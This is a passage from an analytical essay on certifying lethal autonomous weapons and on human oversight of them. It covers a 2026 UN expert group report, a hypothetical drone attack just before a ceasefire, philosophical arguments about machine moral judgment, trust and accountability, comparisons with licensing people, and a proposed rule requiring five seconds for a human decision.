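According to Sari, the June 2026 draft called for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". He points out that this could mean a person must make the assessment, or only that a person must be accountable for it. If accountability is enough, a commander could rely on checks that a well-tested drone makes after launch. The chair's commentary doesn't settle which meaning is correct.

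The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch thought the report didn't reflect all the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The ICRC had made a similar judgment about the draft.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that at the review conference that November, the 128 parties to the conventional weapons convention could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban and settled for the vaguer plan for an instrument.

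Even if that instrument makes testing compulsory, governments may have few ways to check each other's results. In the same statement as its reservation, Turkey said that the expert group's report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript.

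## What a person judges that a test cannot settle

Suppose engineers and lawyers had dealt with all these difficulties, so that the radar-hunting drone made fewer wrong engagements than the best crews in every kind of situation and governments agreed that its own checks satisfied the law. Some philosophers think a person would still have something to contribute at the point of attack.

In a hypothetical case, two armies have agreed to stop fighting at noon. A commander launched an autonomous drone at ten, before she heard about the agreement, and jamming has since cut her link to the drone. At ten to twelve it finds an enemy radar truck driving away from the front with four soldiers inside. They haven't surrendered, and the enemy could use the radar again if the ceasefire collapsed, so the truck is still a lawful target. No civilians are nearby. The drone attacks the truck, although a soldier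 who knew about the ceasefire would probably let it go because killing four people would achieve almost nothing.

This isn't a wrong engagement, and in a trial it would count as a success.

### Rules written in advance

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and B. J. Strawser argued in 2015 that machines can't exercise the judgment such cases need. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) sets out the argument in steps:

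1. A weapon could exercise moral judgment only if someone could reduce that judgment to a complete list of principles, because programmers give computers step-by-step instructions.
2. Nobody can reduce moral judgment to such a list.
3. Therefore the weapon can't exercise moral judgment.

They mainly argue that no such list is possible. They cite John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy goes further and argues that moral judgment responds to each case and doesn't work from general principles at all.

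The radar truck shows why a list is hard to finish. A rule against attacking in the last hour before a ceasefire would have saved the crew. But another radar might be guiding missiles at aircraft then, and the rule would protect it too. An engineer could add an exception for transmitting radars, but the drone would then attack a crew that had left its radar on while packing up. Defence-in-Depth's *AI in Defence of Uncertainty* (2019) adds that people's moral judgment may shift during the action, which makes it hard to code beforehand.

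Commanders expect soldiers to obey rules of engagement, but those rules mostly tell a soldier when she may fire and leave her free to hold back. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, didn't shoot at a half-dressed enemy soldier who ran along the top of a trench holding up his trousers with both hands, though no rule required Orwell to spare him. A programmer who permits a drone to attack radar trucks has in effect ordered it to attack every one it recognises, unless someone has also specified when it should refrain.

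People don't always use this freedom well. Negotiators signed the armistice of 11 November 1918 soon after five in the morning, and it took effect at eleven. Some commanders kept attacking in between, knowing the war was about to end. The historian Joseph Persico estimated that about 2,700 men died that day. A weapon programmed to stop when it received news of the signing would have stopped sooner than those commanders did. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, similarly argue for building weapons that prevent humanitarian errors and friendly fire, which requires much less than a full moral code.

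Philosophical Disquisitions also replies that a machine can learn from many sample cases, so nobody has to write out every principle. This reply is much stronger now than in 2015. A current language model that was told about the ceasefire would probably advise letting the truck go, even without a rule about departing radar crews. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reports that attempts to turn rules of engagement into software have mostly failed, but the 45 articles it reviews date from 2013 to 2023, so they provide little evidence about the latest models.

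But learned judgment brings back the difficulty of certifying a trained network. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, add that choosing which features of a situation a system learns from is partly a choice of moral theory. If the training cases record casualties but not whether the war is ending, the drone can't learn that the ceasefire matters. A supporter of certification therefore has to choose between explicit rules, which testers can check but which may not cover the truck, and learned judgment, which may cover it but which testers can check only on a sample of cases.

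An army could find out how much McDowell's point matters in practice by flying the drone with operators who can veto its attacks, and recording their reason each time they stop a lawful attack on a correctly identified target. Engineers would add those reasons to the requirements. If operators gave 12 new reasons in the first 500 attacks and none in the next 500, the point would have little practical importance for this drone in this kind of war. If they gave another 11 in the second 500, the requirements would clearly be far from complete.

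Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a machine might make fewer mistakes about facts and timing than a soldier. Philosophical Disquisitions gives a hypothetical example in which a soldier with sound moral judgment still selects a morally inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time, because of slowness and misperception, while a machine with no moral judgment does so 5 per cent of the time. People living near the fighting would have good reason to prefer the machine.

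The three philosophers answer that a just war requires those who fight to act for the right reasons. They compare the weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule but is indifferent to the moral reasons for doing so. Many people would object to an army of such soldiers. But the philosophers allow that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh this objection.

### Reliability and trust

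In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Heather Roff and David Danks distinguish two kinds of trust a soldier can have, "thin" and "thick". A soldier has thin trust in a rifle if it works predictably in familiar conditions. She has thick trust in a comrade if she understands his reasons well enough to expect him to act sensibly in conditions nobody trained him for.

A commander might trust a lieutenant to deal with the departing truck even if they had never discussed ceasefires, because she knows what he cares about. Trials of the drone can't give her that kind of confidence. A drone that tests well is even worse for the truck's crew, because a drone that attacks radar trucks more reliably is more likely to kill them.

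Roff and Danks think that weapons able to adapt to new situations fit neither category. Such weapons are less predictable than ordinary equipment, but they don't have human beliefs and desires that a soldier could come to know. The two researchers suggest three ways to build trust, which an army might need to combine:

- a specialist handler, like those who work with military animals
- training the weapon together with its unit, perhaps starting with low-stakes missions
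- a new way of developing and buying weapons, so that everyone involved understands them

A sceptic can reply that people trust their lives to many devices, such as pacemakers, because of the devices' record alone. People also infer each other's values largely from behaviour, often wrongly, and they can't always explain their own decisions. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, discusses the demand for explainable weapons alongside the limits of human deliberation.

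The reply works well for devices with a narrow task. A pacemaker does much the same job every day, and nobody needs it to judge whether that job has become pointless. In an unfamiliar situation, a person's past behaviour is usually a better guide than a machine's, because the people judging her share most of her instincts and can guess how she will respond. Testers can't make the same guess about a network whose output changes when a vehicle turns by eight degrees. If newer systems generalize more like people do, their records will deserve more weight, but testers would have to show that they do by using situations the systems had never encountered.

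In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks says a person should examine the weapon and its context and make a "go/no-go decision" before the mission begins. He doesn't conclude that somebody must watch every attack. He warns that an enemy would try to press any off switch, and that an army may not be able to recall a weapon once it has started. The commander could have made the decision at ten o'clock and still lost the chance to spare the crew, because the news of the ceasefire came later, so a shorter mission would have helped more.

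### Who answers for the deaths

The families of the four soldiers might ask who decided to kill the soldiers ten minutes before the fighting stopped. An official had certified the drone three years earlier for attacks on radar trucks, but he never considered this truck, and the commander did not know about it.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that international law should prohibit autonomous weapons because nobody could reasonably be blamed if one committed a war crime. Schieman replies in *The Soldier's Share* that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for wrongful killings by these weapons.

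Schieman's position is persuasive because people can be responsible for a death without having chosen the victim. An officer who orders a minefield is responsible for where it goes, even if she never sees who steps on a mine. Danks tells Increment that in modern Western militaries, the person who deployed an autonomous weapon would be responsible if something went wrong. The drone's commander might have to explain why she launched, during peace talks, a weapon she might be unable to recall, and the official might have to explain why his certificate allowed two-hour missions without a working link.

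But both could explain only why they accepted a risk of pointless deaths, whereas a soldier who fired at the truck might have to give a reason for killing these four people at that moment. *Crimes of Dispassion* quotes the philosopher Günther Anders, who feared that people could take part in actions whose effects lie "beyond the horizon of our eyes and imagination". The official who signed a document about radar trucks is in much the same position.

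The same objection may apply to an artillery officer firing at coordinates. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins ask whether moral concerns about autonomous weapons differ from those about long-distance weapons that people guide. If they don't, an army that accepts cruise missiles can't consistently reject the drone on this objection alone.

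Armies could also give the certifier a continuing responsibility. The certificate could name an officer who must investigate each disputed attack and can suspend the drone's use. She might find that the radar crew died because nobody had planned for a ceasefire, and require a way to recall the drones. This would not help the four soldiers, but it could prevent similar deaths.

### Licensing a pilot or a surgeon

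Societies already test some people, such as surgeons, in advance and then trust them to make life-and-death decisions without approving each one. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020) traces the certification of skilled workers back to the craft guilds of the 12th century. A supporter of the substitution claim could ask why an army shouldn't examine a drone just as thoroughly and then let it operate.

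Charisi and colleagues explain that a product's certificate covers its operation within set parameters, whereas a person's licence shows that she has the understanding and skills her duties require. Naval aviation uses both. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* describes clearing an aircraft for flight as an engineering process, but qualifying a military pilot as "largely a trust process". The commanding officer trusts the pilot to make good decisions when conditions aren't normal.

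A practical test of a person can be short. If a learner completes a 40-minute driving test without a serious mistake, the formula for clean trials rules out only a rate worse than about one serious mistake every 13 minutes. Examiners can accept such weak statistical evidence because they assume a great deal about the candidate without testing it, including that she can tell a child from a dog and understands that saving a life matters more than arriving on time. An authority couldn't make these assumptions about a drone.

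The licensing comparison supports part of the case for certification. It shows that dangerous work can be controlled without approving every decision, and that examiners needn't list every situation in advance. But a licensed person must still exercise judgment on the day, and the licence identifies someone fit to do so. A surgeon who opens up a patient and finds that the planned operation would be useless can stop. To deserve a similar licence, the drone would have to recognise that destroying the radar truck had become pointless, and break off. Trials of how well it recognises radars provide no evidence that it can do this.

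An investigator can also ask a surgeon why she acted as she did, and a regulator can take away her licence. Fisher and colleagues argue that certifiers sometimes need to know why a machine acted as it did, too. A car that speeds because it has stored the wrong speed limit has a different problem from one that speeds to avoid an accident.

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research organisation, examined how machines might be licensed in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016). Testers can't comprehensively test a system whose behaviour changes as it learns, so an authority would license it only within limits identified during testing, and evidence would build up throughout its development and use. IDA suggests that some licences might cover only particular combinations of people and machines, much as a driver and a car are both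 licensed for certain conditions. The radar-hunting drone might then be licensed for use only while a trained operator was connected to it.

Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues suggest in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (2026) that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust in machines than technical checklists do. That could be a drawback for weapons. If a drone passes something like a pilot's exam, commanders may assume it also has the common sense that examiners take for granted in pilots.

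### Requiring both tests and a person

Under some proposals, armies would test their weapons thoroughly and still keep people involved. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* applies the just war tradition, best known for its principles on when to go to war and how to fight, to how states prepare for war. It argues that a state must rigorously test AI-enabled weapons before using them and think carefully about which tasks to give to machines and which to people. The state should also avoid alarming its rivals so much that they rush untested weapons into service.

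Under this proposal, testers would compare a weapon with the alternatives, including using a person for some of its tasks. They would keep testing throughout the weapon's life, and the army would gradually give the weapon more freedom to act, "as with medical residents". To address Roff and Danks's concern about values, testers would also check that the weapon's performance follows ethical principles, such as those on protecting civilians. The attack on the radar truck would probably pass that check, because it was lawful and endangered no civilians. Comparing the drone with a person would reveal more if the trials included lawful attacks that a sensible soldier would refuse to make.

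In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon could use lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

ARI would also require AI systems to meet standards for robustness, human oversight, verification, explainability and privacy before the Pentagon awarded a contract. The manufacturer would have to document the system's known failures, the conditions in which testers had validated it and the uses for which it wasn't certified. For the radar-hunting drone, this documentation might exclude missions during ceasefire talks, but only if someone had foreseen that situation.

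The five-second rule would have saved the radar crew regardless of what an operator thought, because nobody could make a decision over the jammed link and the drone couldn't have attacked without a waiver. But commanders would have the strongest reason to seek waivers when they expected jamming, and ARI itself warns that the risks are greatest when people can't recall a weapon.

If the link does work, an operator given five seconds may approve without any real judgment. ARI bases its figure partly on a laboratory study of drivers, in which volunteers watched short traffic clips and then reconstructed where the cars were. It concludes that people can't build even minimal awareness in less than about three seconds, and that meaningful gains continue until about seven. Yet the same proposal says operators with ten seconds or less can't understand and override a machine's recommendation. ARI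 calls five seconds a minimum and says operators also need training, well-designed screens and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

An operator who had followed the ceasefire talks all morning might need only five seconds to decide to spare the truck, while one who had just switched from another drone might see a correctly identified radar and press the button. At five seconds each, a single operator could approve 5,000 attacks in just under seven hours.

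Adding a human step doesn't guarantee a human decision either. ARI recounts that after Patriot shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before they could fire. An officer later ordered launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them, but the change automatically started the engagement that killed the US Navy pilot.

Testers could measure whether a decision window gives operators enough time to exercise judgment. They could show operators hundreds of simulated attacks, including some on targets that were correctly identified but that a panel of experienced officers agreed were senseless to hit. If operators stopped 30 per cent of those senseless attacks when they had five seconds and 80 per cent when they had thirty, Congress would have good reason to require the longer window for any target that wasn't about to escape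 or open fire.
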